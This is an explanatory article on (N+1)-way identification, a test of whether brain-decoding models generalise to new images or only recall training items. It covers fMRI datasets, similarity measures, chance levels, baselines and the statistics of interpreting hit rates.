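# Testing for generalisation by identifying a new item among all training items

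## What does it mean to identify an item a model was never trained on?

(N+1)-way identification tests whether a predictive model generalises to new items or only reproduces patterns from its training. The model receives a signal, such as a recording of someone's brain activity as they look at a photograph, and predicts a description of what caused it. The tester compares that description with the true item, which was not in the training set, and with all N items that were. The prediction counts as correct only if it matches the true item better than it matches any training item. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) applied the test to systems that turn brain scans into pictures. Most of the evidence about the test comes from that field, brain decoding.

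### Decoders, feature vectors and similarity

A decoder is a model that maps a measured signal to a prediction about its cause. Shirakawa and colleagues prefer the word "translator". In brain decoding, the signal usually comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and a recording is a list with one number per voxel.

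The prediction is also a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that describes an item by the values a fixed network computes from it. VGG19, for example, is a 19-layer network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories, and the outputs of any one of its layers for a photograph form a feature vector. CLIP, a network trained on images together with text, produces vectors for pictures and for captions. Because the network stays fixed, anyone can compute the true vector of any photograph, including ones the person in the scanner has never seen. A decoder's output can therefore match an item outside the training set.

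To fit a decoder, researchers collect recordings for a set of training items, compute each item's feature vector, and estimate the weights that best map the recordings to the vectors, often with linear regression. They leave the test items out of this step. At test time, the decoder receives only the recording for a test item and predicts that item's feature vector.

That vector never equals the true one exactly, so identification needs a measure of closeness. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

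cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Pearson's correlation is the same quantity after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries. Take a prediction (3, 1, 2). Its cosine and its correlation with (6, 2, 4) are both 1, since neither measure depends on overall size. With (13, 11, 12) the correlation is still 1, while the cosine drops to about 0.95. Identification uses only the ranking: the tester computes the similarity between the prediction and each member of a candidate pool, the set of items among which the true one must be picked, and selects the highest.

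Machine-learning researchers call a correct prediction about something absent from training "zero-shot". The term covers two tasks of different difficulty. The model may have to identify a new photograph of a familiar kind of thing, such as another giraffe after dozens in training, or a kind of thing that was not in training at all.

### Recall, category and item

Suppose the training set contains many photographs of giraffes, and someone in the scanner looks at a new one, of a giraffe drinking at a waterhole. A decoder that has in effect stored its training patterns could return the vector of the training giraffe whose brain recording is most similar to the new one. A decoder that has learned only the category could return a vector close to the average giraffe. A decoder that generalises to individual items would return a vector closer to that of this photograph than to that of any other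 giraffe, stored or new. All three vectors would produce a picture of a giraffe, which an observer could easily take as evidence that the system has read a new image from the brain.

Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) separated some of these abilities in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, well before image generators made the confusion pressing. They defined three tasks, each of which starts from the brain activity that an image evokes. In classification, the decoder predicts the image's label, such as "dog". In identification, it picks out the image from a finite set that contains it. In reconstruction, it produces the image without a set to choose from. Kay and colleagues point out that these definitions don't specify the decoder's training data. A classifier can identify individual images if each image is its own class and the researchers have already recorded the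 brain's response to it, but it has no class to assign to a new image.

### Early identification studies

Kay and colleagues set out to identify photographs for which they had no earlier recordings. Two of the researchers viewed 1,750 greyscale natural photographs while a scanner recorded activity in their early visual areas V1, V2 and V3. The team used these recordings to estimate a model for each voxel, describing how its response depends on the position, orientation and spatial frequency (fineness) of the patterns in an image. The same two researchers then viewed 120 new photographs, 13 times each. The models predicted the activity that each new photograph should evoke, and the team selected the photograph whose predicted activity correlated best with the measured activity.

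The researchers picked the right photograph 92% of the time for one person (110 of 120) and 72% for the other (86 of 120), against a chance level of 0.8%. These rates used data averaged over the 13 viewings, and the rates from single viewings were 51% and 32%. When they enlarged the pool to 1,000 photographs, the first person's rate fell only to 82%.

Kay and colleagues extrapolated to pools too large to compute. They estimated h, the share of all images whose predicted activity would correlate better with the measured activity than the correct image's would. If the other s − 1 images in a pool of size s are drawn at random, the method picks the correct image with probability (1 − h)^(s−1). By this formula, the first person's identification rate would stay above 10% up to a pool of 10^11.3 images, or about 200 billion. The extrapolation agreed with a test on an actual pool of six million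 images. But the figure depends on the other images being random. The photographs the method chose by mistake tended to look like the correct one, so identification would be much harder in a pool of similar images than in a random pool of the same size.

None of these pools contained a training photograph. The extra 999 images in the large pool came from a separate library, so the experiment did not test whether a new image would match its recording better than the images used to fit the model. Kay and colleagues tested recall on the same data in another way. They took the recording for each new photograph, found the most similar of the 1,750 stored recordings, and chose whichever of the 120 new photographs most resembled the photograph paired with that stored recording. When they measured resemblance by pixel brightness, this lookup was right for two of the 120 photographs in one person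 and one in the other, which is no better than guessing. When they measured it by local contrast, the lookup was right for six and seven.

The lookup identified only six or seven of 120 items correctly, far too few to account for rates of 92% and 72%, so Kay and colleagues' models must have captured something more general than a list of stored responses. But the lookup's score is still six or seven times the chance rate, and it used only stored patterns. A model can therefore score above chance in a pool of new items by recall alone.

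Kay and colleagues predicted brain activity from images and compared candidates as patterns of brain activity. Two other early studies worked in the same direction. *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2008) predicted the activity for a noun from how often it occurs with verbs such as "eat" and "push" in a huge body of text. It matched two held-out nouns to their two scans with a mean accuracy of 0.77 over nine participants, where chance is 0.50. The mean fell to 0.62 when both nouns came from one category, such as celery and corn, so much of the success evidently came from differences between categories. *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (Brouwer and Heeger, 2009) fitted a model of colour tuning to voxel responses and recovered colours left out of the fitting. An ordinary classifier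 was equally accurate on the trained colours but could not recover the left-out ones.

Later decoders mostly run the other way, from brain activity to a description of the image. In an early example, *Visual Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity*, Miyawaki, Uchida and colleagues (2008) showed people 440 random patterns on a 10 × 10 grid and trained many small decoders, each to predict the contrast in one patch of the grid. The combined outputs reproduced letters and geometric shapes, although training had included only random patterns. They also picked out the right random pattern far more often than chance in pools of up to 10 million. The grid allows 2^100 different images, so storing the 440 training patterns would not explain the result. The decoder worked on new images because it predicted the parts separately and then combined them.

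Horikawa and Kamitani (2017) applied this approach to feature vectors from a deep network in *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features*. They trained decoders on 1,200 photographs from 150 categories and tested them on 50 photographs from 50 other categories. They then selected the category whose average vector correlated best with the prediction, drawing candidates from more than 15,000 ImageNet categories. Their main accuracy figures come from choices between only two candidates. Because the candidates were category averages, success showed that a new kind of object could be identified, but not whether the prediction could identify a particular photograph.

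### From feature vectors to pictures

Most current systems for reconstructing images add a generator, which produces an image from the feature vector that the decoder predicts from brain data. The generator never receives the brain data directly.

The decoder in *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* (Shen, Horikawa and colleagues, 2019) has a separate linear model for each unit in VGG19. The generator starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to reduce the squared difference between its VGG19 features and the decoder's predictions. An optional second network keeps the result looking like a natural photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues call this method iCNN and compare it with two newer ones, StableDiffusionReconstruction (Takagi and Nishimoto) and Brain-Diffuser (Ozcelik and VanRullen). Both predict one set of features for a rough initial image and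 another set from CLIP. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind text-to-image software, then reworks the rough image, guided by the CLIP features.

Diffusion models produce realistic pictures from almost any input, which weakens realism as evidence that a system has captured what the person saw. A realistic reconstruction was fair evidence of this when realistic output was hard to achieve. Shirakawa and colleagues argue that the probability that a realistic-looking reconstruction is truthful falls as realism becomes easier to produce without truth.

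They also showed how far appearances can mislead. They shuffled each voxel's values across the test recordings, which destroys any information about which picture the person had seen, and fed the result to StableDiffusionReconstruction. Then they generated five images for each target and kept the one most similar to it, as Takagi and Nishimoto had done when presenting their results. Many of the selected pictures still looked convincing. (The Brain-Diffuser study did not select its images in this way.)

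The generator can also lose information that the decoder has recovered. Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators the true features of a target photograph instead of features decoded from brain data. The two diffusion-based methods produced pictures with similar content but a visibly different appearance, while iCNN came close to the original. A picture may therefore be better or worse than the prediction used to generate it. Comparing feature vectors before generating a picture avoids both problems.

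### The Natural Scenes Dataset and Deeprecon

Two collections of brain recordings supply most of the results. The larger is the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), for which eight people viewed photographs from Microsoft's COCO collection over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. Each participant who finished saw 9,000 photographs unique to them and 1,000 shared by the whole group, each three times, according to *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*. *Talking to the Brain* puts the total at about 73,000 photographs covering 80 common object categories. Some participants stopped early, and *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* reports that 70,566 photographs were presented. The training and test photographs both come from COCO and are not separated by category, so many test photographs have close counterparts in the training set.

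Deeprecon, which Shen and colleagues recorded from three people, was designed to keep training and test categories separate. Its 1,200 training photographs come from 150 ImageNet categories and its 50 test photographs from 50 others, the same images that Horikawa and Kamitani had used. The test material also includes 40 coloured shapes (five shapes in eight colours) and 10 letters of the alphabet, neither of which appears in the training material. When human raters chose which of two images a reconstructed shape resembled more, they were right 91% of the time. Shen and colleagues concluded that their method was not simply retrieving stored examples, and this inference is sound because the training material had no shapes to retrieve.

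Shirakawa and colleagues obtained recognisable reconstructions from all three methods on NSD, and Brain-Diffuser captured most of the layout and content of the test photographs. The two diffusion-based methods did much worse on Deeprecon, where they turned even plain geometric shapes into realistic scenes that had little to do with what the person had seen. iCNN's reconstructions were faithful to the images people saw in both datasets.

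That contrast fits the suspicion that the newer methods rely on familiar categories, but it could have other causes. NSD has about 30,000 recordings per person and Deeprecon about 8,000, so the newer methods had less data to learn from on Deeprecon. iCNN was also developed on Deeprecon, by a group that shares a senior author, Yukiyasu Kamitani, with the critique. (N+1)-way identification avoids changing datasets because it can run entirely within NSD, with one test photograph and the 8,859 training photographs as candidates.

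## How is the test run?

The test needs a set of N training items and a separate set of test items, with at least one recording for each item. It also needs a similarity measure and a fixed network to compute feature vectors. The tester then follows five steps.

1. Train the decoder on the recordings and feature vectors of the N training items.
2. Give the decoder the recording for one test item and let it predict a feature vector.
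3. Compute the similarity between this prediction and the true vector of the test item, then between the same prediction and the true vector of every training item. This gives N + 1 similarities.
4. Count a hit if the test item has the highest similarity of all, and a miss otherwise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each test item. The score is the percentage of hits.

To write this as a formula, let M be the number of test items, ŷⱼ the prediction for test item j, yⱼ its true vector, t₁ to t_N the true vectors of the training items, and s the similarity measure. Then

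score = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[ s(ŷⱼ, yⱼ) > maxᵢ s(ŷⱼ, tᵢ) ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A tie with a training item counts as a miss.

The training candidates are true vectors computed from the training pictures, so how well the decoder predicts its own training data does not matter. The N training candidates stay the same for every test item, and only the new candidate changes. N counts distinct items rather than recordings, so a photograph that someone saw three times enters the pool once.

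Step 1 excludes everything that belongs to the test items, including their recordings. Some studies have fine-tuned a decoder on the test recordings without the matching pictures. Shirakawa and colleagues object that such a decoder has already been trained on the data that are supposed to stand in for new input. The same caution applies to preprocessing. *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* (2026), a study of electrical activity recorded from the scalp (EEG), estimates its noise correction from training data only.

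### A worked example

Suppose there are three training items with the feature vectors A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1). The test item is T = (0.707, 0.707, 0), which lies halfway between A and B. Two decoders receive the recording for T. Decoder 1 predicts (0.6, 0.5, 0.1) and decoder 2 predicts (0.95, 0.1, 0). Their cosine similarities with the four candidates are:

| Candidate | Decoder 1 | Decoder 2 |
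|---|---|---|
| T (test item) | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| A (training item) | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B (training item) | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| C (training item) | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Result | hit | miss |

For decoder 1, the prediction's similarity with T is (0.6 × 0.707 + 0.5 × 0.707) divided by the prediction's length, 0.787, which gives 0.99. Its similarity with A, the closest training item, is only 0.76. Decoder 2's prediction is almost the same as A and much less similar to T.

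Decoder 2 misses because its prediction is more similar to A, a training item, than to T. Its similarity to T is 0.78, which is not low in itself, and the decoder has correctly detected that T has something in common with A. A prediction is more similar to T than to A only if its second number is more than about 0.41 times its first. This ratio is 0.83 for decoder 1 and 0.11 for decoder 2. To score a hit, a decoder has to detect enough of the B component in the recording to move its prediction away from A.

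### The 8,860-way experiment

Shirakawa and colleagues ran the test on the first participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset, with the same split into training and test photographs as earlier studies. *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* (Ozcelik and VanRullen, 2023) describes this split, which has 8,859 training photographs with 24,980 recordings and 982 test photographs with 2,770 recordings. Each photograph has up to three recordings, which were averaged. This participant's recordings each cover 15,724 voxels, from early visual cortex to higher visual areas.

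Each pool had 8,860 candidates. Shirakawa and colleagues measured similarity by correlation and applied the test to the decoders of two reconstruction methods.

The first method was Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. Its decoders use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. One decoder predicts CLIP vision features, an array of 257 × 768 numbers (197,376 values) computed from the photograph. Another predicts CLIP text features, an array of 77 × 768 numbers (59,136 values) computed from the photograph's captions. The second method was iCNN, for which Shirakawa and colleagues tested several intermediate layers of VGG19 separately.

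Both kinds of CLIP features scored nearly 0%. For almost every test photograph, at least one training photograph matched the prediction better than the photograph the person was looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues describe identification performance as moderate for the intermediate layers of VGG19. Uniform guessing would be right once in 8,860 attempts, or about 0.01% of the time, so a moderate rate is far above chance.

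Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the CLIP decoder fails at zero-shot prediction even though the test photographs show the same kinds of scene as the training photographs. This is a stronger claim than saying that it fails on unfamiliar kinds of picture. They say that the VGG19 features generalise to some degree. Based on this result and their other analyses, they describe the CLIP decoder as mainly a classifier, which finds the category of a picture while the diffusion model invents the rest.

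The difference between the two methods is clear, but its cause is less clear because they use different decoders as well as different features. Brain-Diffuser predicts every feature from the same set of voxels, while iCNN uses a sparse decoder, which selects a separate set of voxels for each feature. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) shows that these two designs can behave very differently when training data are scarce. To find out how much the features contribute, a tester would have to train both kinds of decoder on both kinds of features.

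The result also comes from one person. The dataset is well suited to repeating the test with other participants, because they all saw the same test photographs but different training photographs. If the same test photographs were misses for several people, the particular training photographs in each pool would be an unlikely cause.

### Choosing a similarity measure

Shirakawa and colleagues used correlation, whereas the worked example uses cosine similarity. With correlation, decoder 1 in the example would still score a hit and decoder 2 a miss. In other cases the two measures give different results, because adding a constant to every entry can change cosine similarity but not correlation. Of the candidates (13, 11, 12) and (3, 1, 1.5), the first is closer to the prediction (3, 1, 2) by correlation and the second is closer by cosine similarity. Correlation is safer if the overall level of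 a feature vector carries no information about the item, and cosine similarity is safer if it does.

Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, is riskier because the score then depends partly on how strongly the tester has penalised the weights. The penalty in ridge regression pulls the weights towards zero, which tends to make predictions too short. Suppose that the training set in the worked example also contained a short vector, D = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Decoder 1's prediction is 0.25 away from T and 0.51 away from D, so it is still a hit. If the prediction shrinks to half its length, (0.3, 0.25, 0.05), it is 0.61 away from T and only 0.19 away from D, so it becomes a miss. Its cosine similarity is still 0.99 with T and 0.88 with D, because its direction has not changed.

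### Choosing a feature space

The feature space determines which differences between items count. CLIP text features describe a photograph only through its captions, so two photographs with nearly the same caption count as nearly the same item, however different they look, and a hit is evidence about what a caption would mention. The intermediate layers of VGG19 preserve much more of the picture, so a hit there is evidence about visual detail. Shirakawa and colleagues tried to recover photographs from the true features of single layers by adjusting pixels until the features matched. This worked reasonably well up to about the 11th of the 19 layers, and up to the 15th with the help of a generator trained on natural images.

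The tester must also choose which features from a network to compare. According to Ozcelik and VanRullen, the first of the 257 rows of CLIP vision features represents the category of the picture, and the other 256 represent patches of it. Correlating the whole array therefore gives most of the weight to the patches. If the tester uses only the first row, the test is mostly about category, and training pictures of the same kind of thing are harder to distinguish from the new one.

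The score also depends on how the network was trained. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compares standard CLIP with versions trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations to a picture designed to mislead a network. On Horikawa and Kamitani's recordings, decoders retrieved the right image more often when they predicted the resistant versions' features than when they predicted standard CLIP's. A low score with one version of CLIP is therefore weak evidence about what the brain recordings contain.

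These networks may also have been trained on the test items. CLIP learned from a vast number of pictures on the internet, and Shirakawa and colleagues point out that these probably include public collections such as COCO, the source of the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The decoder was not trained on the test photographs, but the network that defines its feature space may have been. Testing with pictures that have never been online would remove this doubt.

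### One test item in the pool, or all of them

In the standard procedure, each pool contains a single test item, so a miss always means that some training item matched the prediction better than the true item did. A tester could instead put all the test items into one pool, which in the Natural Scenes Dataset would make 8,859 + 982 = 9,841 candidates. This is closer to a real search, in which the decoder has no information about which candidates are new. But the better match could then be either a training item or another test item, so the tester has to report the two kinds of miss separately.

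Most studies leave the training items out of the candidate pool, as Kay and colleagues did. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025), for example, looks for the correct image among 100 test images, or 50 for one dataset, and attributes part of the good performance on that dataset to the smaller pool. Leaving out the training items usually raises a decoder's score.

The similarity of the candidates matters as much as their number. Many EEG studies use 200 test images, each showing a different kind of object. *Neuroscience-inspired Staged Representation Learning with Disentangled Coarse- and Fine-Grained Semantics* (2026) notes that success in this pool mainly reflects the ability to tell kinds of object apart. The study adds 11 images of each kind, for a total of 2,400, and keeps the same EEG recordings. It then reports separately whether the decoder retrieves an image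 of the right kind and whether it retrieves the exact image.

In (N+1)-way identification, the tester can also record which training item ranked first on each miss and whether it belongs to the same category as the test item. This record can distinguish two decoders that both score 0%, one because it selects other giraffes when the person sees a giraffe, and the other because it selects buses and pizzas.

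### First place, top k or median rank

Counting only first-place matches ignores near misses. A common alternative is top-k accuracy, which counts a hit whenever the true item is among the k best matches. In (N+1)-way identification, a top-5 hit means that at most four training items matched the prediction better than the test item did.

The choice of k can change a result considerably. *Sparse Visual Aggregation and Direction-Aware Temporal Encoding for Zero-Shot Neural Visual Decoding* (2026) reports results for k = 1 and k = 5 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Within individual participants, the right image came first 50.25% of the time and was in the top five 75.05% of the time. Across participants, the figures were 4.70% and 16.45%. A larger k also raises the chance level, which in a pool of 200 is 0.5% for first place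 and 2.5% for the top five.

Some feature spaces also gain more than others from a larger k. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, FARE-4, one of the resistant versions, had low accuracy when only first place counted but recovered at higher values of k, so a comparison based on first place alone would have understated its performance.

Median rank avoids the choice of k. The tester notes the position of each test item in its ranking, from 1 to N + 1, and takes the middle value. If a decoder ranks five test items at 1, 2, 3, 40 and 6,000 in pools of 8,860, its first-place score is 20%, its top-5 score is 60% and its median rank is 3. A decoder that ranks them at 1, 900, 2,000, 4,000 and 7,000 also has a first-place score of 20%, but its median rank is 2,000, compared with about 4,430 for guessing. The mean rank is less useful because one very bad prediction can dominate it. For the first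 decoder the mean is 1,209, which is far from all five actual ranks.

Median rank cannot replace the first-place score. A decoder that always identifies the right category, but only the category, can still have a good median rank because it places the test item above thousands of items from other categories. Only the first-place score requires the test item to rank above every training item in its own category. Reporting both scores shows whether a decoder that rarely ranks the test item first tends to place it near the top or far down the list.

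### Averaging repeated recordings

Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers often show each test item several times and average the recordings. If the noise is independent from one viewing to the next, averaging n recordings divides its typical size by √n, which is about 1.7 for three recordings and about 9 for 80. *Mind captioning*, which uses the same 8,859 training and 982 test photographs as Ozcelik and VanRullen, likewise averages up to three recordings per photograph. *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* uses EEG recordings of 80 viewings of each of 200 test images. It reports results for the average of all 80 and for each of the 16,000 single recordings, since a live system would have only one recording to use.

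Averaging recordings can raise a score even though the decoder has learned nothing more, as it did in Kay and colleagues' study. Two (N+1)-way scores are therefore comparable only if they are based on similar numbers of recordings. A low score from single recordings may only mean that the signal was weak, so a tester should average as many recordings as are available before concluding that the decoder relies on recall.

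Researchers can also average the predictions instead of the recordings. The two methods give the same result for a linear decoder, because the prediction from an average recording equals the average of the separate predictions, but they can differ for a non-linear one. Averaging predictions works across people even though their recordings have different numbers of voxels. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* reports retrieval from single recordings, from predictions averaged within each person, and from predictions averaged over everyone. The last measures how much the group's recordings together reveal about a picture, which may be much more than any one person's recordings reveal.

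### Settling the choices in advance

A tester who tries two similarity measures, five network layers and three values of k has 30 scores to choose from, and the best will be too high partly by luck. *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* avoided this by choosing its decoder's settings on 10% of the training concepts and scoring the test set only once. Those concepts were held out entirely, so the trial run involved new kinds of object, as the real test did. For (N+1)-way identification, the held-out items would serve as the test items in the trial run, and the remaining training items would fill the pool.

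## What is the chance level, and when does a score exceed it?

A uniform random guess among N training items and one new item picks the new item with probability 1/(N + 1), which is the nominal chance level. In the experiment by Shirakawa and colleagues, it is 1/8,860, or about 0.011%.

The same figure applies to any prediction that is independent of the candidates, provided that the test item and the training items come from the same source. Some feature vectors lie close to many others and rank high against almost any prediction, but the new item is as likely to have such a vector as any training item, so every candidate is equally likely to come first. This reasoning doesn't hold when the prediction depends on the training items, as it does for every trained decoder, so a decoder can score below nominal chance as well as above it.

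### How many hits does guessing produce?

With one attempt at 1/8,860 for each of the 982 test photographs, guessing yields 0.11 hits on average.

The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible count. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of imagined speech, uses it in this form: with n attempts and c equally likely candidates, the probability of at least z hits is

P(at least z hits) = Σ C(n, i) (1/c)^i (1 − 1/c)^(n−i), summed from i = z to n,

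where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. That study had few recordings, so its thresholds were well above theoretical chance. To be significant at the 5% level, a two-way choice repeated 80 times needed 58.75% correct, not just over 50%.

For n = 982 and c = 8,860, guessing produces one or more hits with probability 0.105 and two or more with probability 0.006. At the usual 5% level, a result is therefore significant if the decoder gets at least two hits. But two hits are a score of only 0.2%, so significance here shows only that the decoder does slightly better than guessing.

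Zero hits are even less informative about chance, because guessing produces them about 90% of the time. They are also compatible at the 5% level with a true hit rate of up to 0.3%, about 27 times nominal chance. A tester would need about 26,500 test items without a hit to show that a decoder scores below nominal chance.

These calculations assume that hits are independent. But all 982 pools share the same training photographs, and some test photographs resemble each other, so hits may come in groups. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, gives a simple model of the effect. If every pair among n results has correlation ρ, the n results carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. With a correlation of 0.01, 982 results carry as much information as about 91 independent ones. Two hits on nearly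 identical photographs are therefore much weaker evidence than the probability of 0.006 suggests.

### What if the decoder recovers only the category?

Nominal chance is the right comparison for a decoder that has recovered nothing. Many decoders recover at least what kind of thing a photograph shows, and this alone raises the expected score.

Shirakawa and colleagues found about 40 clusters of subject matter in the dataset, such as giraffes and tennis. Suppose that all 40 are the same size, and that a decoder always recovers the right cluster and then guesses uniformly among its photographs, new and old alike. Each cluster contains about 221 training photographs, so adding the test photograph makes 222 candidates. The hit rate from category alone (category-only chance) is therefore 1/222, or 0.45%, which is about 40 times nominal chance.

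The table compares the two kinds of guesser over 982 test photographs.

| Hits | Score | Probability of at least this many by uniform guessing | Probability of at least this many by guessing within the right cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.105 | 0.988 |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.006 | 0.935 |
| 5 | 0.51% | less than 0.000001 | 0.452 |
| 9 | 0.92% | less than 0.000001 | 0.036 |

A decoder that recovers only the photograph's category would thus score significantly above nominal chance about 93% of the time. At least nine hits are needed to beat category-only chance at the 5% level. A score of two to eight hits is significant evidence that the decoder has recovered some information, but the category alone could explain the score.

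The chance level is nearly the same when clusters differ in size, as long as the test photographs are spread across the clusters in the same proportions as the training photographs and no cluster is tiny. If a cluster has m training photographs, a guesser within it has a 1 in m + 1 chance of being right. Large clusters have lower hit rates but also supply more of the test photographs, and these two effects nearly cancel, so the average hit rate is close to the number of clusters divided by N.

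Category-only chance depends heavily on the number of clusters. A decoder might recover a category as narrow as "giraffes near water", and with 400 clusters of about 22 training photographs each, category-only chance rises to 4.3%. No single value is correct, so a tester who reports category-only chance should also report the clusters used to calculate it.

The same correction applies to pools without training items. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (Ciferri, Ferrante and Toschi, 2026) used the same split of the dataset but searched only the 982 test photographs, where nominal chance is 0.10%. Its ridge regression decoder ranked the right photograph first 15.8% of the time, and its best decoder 24.3%, about 155 and 239 times nominal chance. If these photographs also fall into 40 equal clusters, category-only chance is about 4%, and the scores are only about four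 and six times that level.

### Why can recall score below both levels?

Both calculations treat the new photograph as a candidate on equal terms with the training photographs, but a decoder that relies on recall favours the training photographs. If the decoder always returns the stored vector of a training photograph, that photograph is also in the pool and its similarity with the prediction is exactly 1, so it always ranks first. The score is then 0%, even if the decoder always chooses a photograph from the right category. Blends of several stored vectors also tend to favour training items, though less reliably.

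The meaning of zero hits therefore depends on the chance level. Uniform guessing produces 982 misses about 90% of the time, while guessing within the right cluster does so only about 1.2% of the time. That result is good evidence against fair guessing within the right cluster, but it is consistent with both recall and complete failure. Recording which training items ranked first can help distinguish recall from complete failure.

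For this reason, a tester should report the number of hits as well as the percentage. Shirakawa and colleagues describe the CLIP score as nearly 0%, which could mean zero, two or nine hits. In this illustration, zero would be unlikely for a category-only guesser, two would exceed nominal chance, and nine would exceed both chance levels.

### Measuring the baseline

A tester can also measure how often hits occur without the relevant information, for example by shuffling which prediction is paired with which test item. *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding* (2026) does this for a decoder of digits that people say silently to themselves. It keeps the decoder's predictions fixed and randomly reorders the 1,000 test labels 100,000 times. The decoder's accuracy was 22.6% with the correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing. With reordered labels, it scored 12.3% or more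 in at most 1% of cases.

In (N+1)-way identification, the tester would take the prediction for one test photograph, put a different test photograph in the pool, and check whether it outranks all the training photographs. The 982 photographs allow 963,342 such mismatched pairs. If the true rate were 1/8,860, they would produce about 109 hits, enough for a reasonable estimate. This baseline is better than the formula because it includes any advantage that the training items have with this particular decoder. It may be far below nominal chance.

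Shuffling within categories gives a stricter baseline. The tester replaces a photograph of a giraffe only with another giraffe photograph. A decoder that has recovered only the category should produce as many hits with the wrong giraffe as with the right one. If the items are divided into 40 equal clusters, about 23,000 mismatched pairs remain.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) propose both comparisons in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of research on reconstructing imagined pictures. They give the trained system the brain data from another trial, score the output against the original target, and subtract this score from the one obtained with the correct trial's data. A system that decodes only the category still has a positive difference when the other trial can come from any picture, but not when it must come from the same category. Zhang and colleagues present the difference as a diagnostic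 that still needs validation, and say that even a positive result within categories does not validate all the visual detail in a reconstruction. Of ten studies they examined, one reported a control of this general kind in a way that readers could fully check, and five did so partially.

Retraining the decoder on shuffled labels tests whether the analysis can produce a good score from data with no signal. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, reran most of their analyses 200 times in this way. For five imagined phrases, where chance is 20%, the average accuracy with shuffled labels was 19.7%. They explain that a model trained on shuffled labels learns a mapping that runs slightly opposite to the held-out data, so comparing real results with this lowered baseline would make them look too significant. They therefore used binomial thresholds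 and tests across participants to decide whether accuracy exceeded chance, and used the shuffled labels only to check the analysis. Accuracy with the real labels was 31.5%, and all 15 participants reached the individual threshold of 23.5%.

A tester can also measure a baseline by giving the decoder shuffled brain data, as Shirakawa and colleagues did with a reconstruction method. But shuffling each voxel separately combines values from different recordings, so the decoder receives patterns unlike any real brain activity and may respond unusually. Swapping whole recordings avoids this problem. Whichever method a tester chooses, a baseline measured for one decoder should not be used for another. In *BrainBits*, Shaw, Katz and Barbu (2024) recommend reporting a random baseline for each reconstruction method, along with the best score it could reach.

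### Restricting the pool to one category

A tester can change the candidates instead of shuffling. In *Many Brains, One Geometry*, Khajehnejad, Tronti and colleagues (2026) trained one decoder on eight collections of brain recordings and searched for the right image among the test images from seven of them. By chance, the right image would rank in the top ten 0.08% of the time. The researchers point out that a decoder could beat this figure just by recognising which collection a recording came from, since that would rule out most of the candidates. A tester therefore also needs to compare scores with chance among the remaining candidates.

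They then kept the pool size fixed and drew more and more of the wrong candidates from the same cluster as the right one. Top-ten accuracy fell only moderately and stayed well above chance even when every wrong candidate came from that cluster. This is good evidence that the decoder recovered more than the cluster. The training images were not in the pool, so the result does not show that the right image would outrank them. *From "What-If" to "What-Is"* (2026) also reports higher scores with randomly chosen alternatives than with closely matched ones, using the 982 shared photographs of the Natural Scenes Dataset.

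In (N+1)-way identification, a same-category pool contains the test item and only the training items from its category. This makes the test easier, because a test item that outranks all the training items also outranks those in its own category. If a decoder scores 5% in the full pool and 6% in the same-category pool, then in nearly all its full-pool misses, at least one training item from the correct category outranks the test item. If it scores 40% in the same-category pool, then in many of those misses, only training items from other categories outrank the test item.

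### How much evidence is a hit?

Kamitani and Shirakawa give a general account of why these baselines matter. They consider how strongly a convincing result supports the claim that the output contains information about its target, in this case the picture that the person saw. The strength of this support is the likelihood ratio

Λ = Pr(convincing result, given target information) / Pr(convincing result, given no target information).

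If the ratio is 1, the result provides no evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that the size of the ratio depends mostly on the denominator, because good decoders often produce convincing results.

They illustrate this with assumed figures. If genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90% of the time, the ratio for realism is about 1.06. Now suppose the reconstruction must identify the true picture among 100 candidates. A genuine one succeeds with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.01, so the ratio is 90. With only two candidates, a spurious reconstruction succeeds half the time, so the ratio for a single trial cannot exceed 2.

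The figure of 0.01 holds only if a spurious reconstruction does no better than uniform guessing. Suppose ten of the 100 candidates belong to the right category and the spurious reconstruction reveals only the category. It then succeeds with probability 0.1, and the ratio falls from 90 to 9. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the reciprocal of this probability the effective number of options, which here is 10, compared with a nominal 100. They call the overestimate from using the nominal number "phantom evidence" and measure it as the logarithm of the ratio of the nominal to the effective number.

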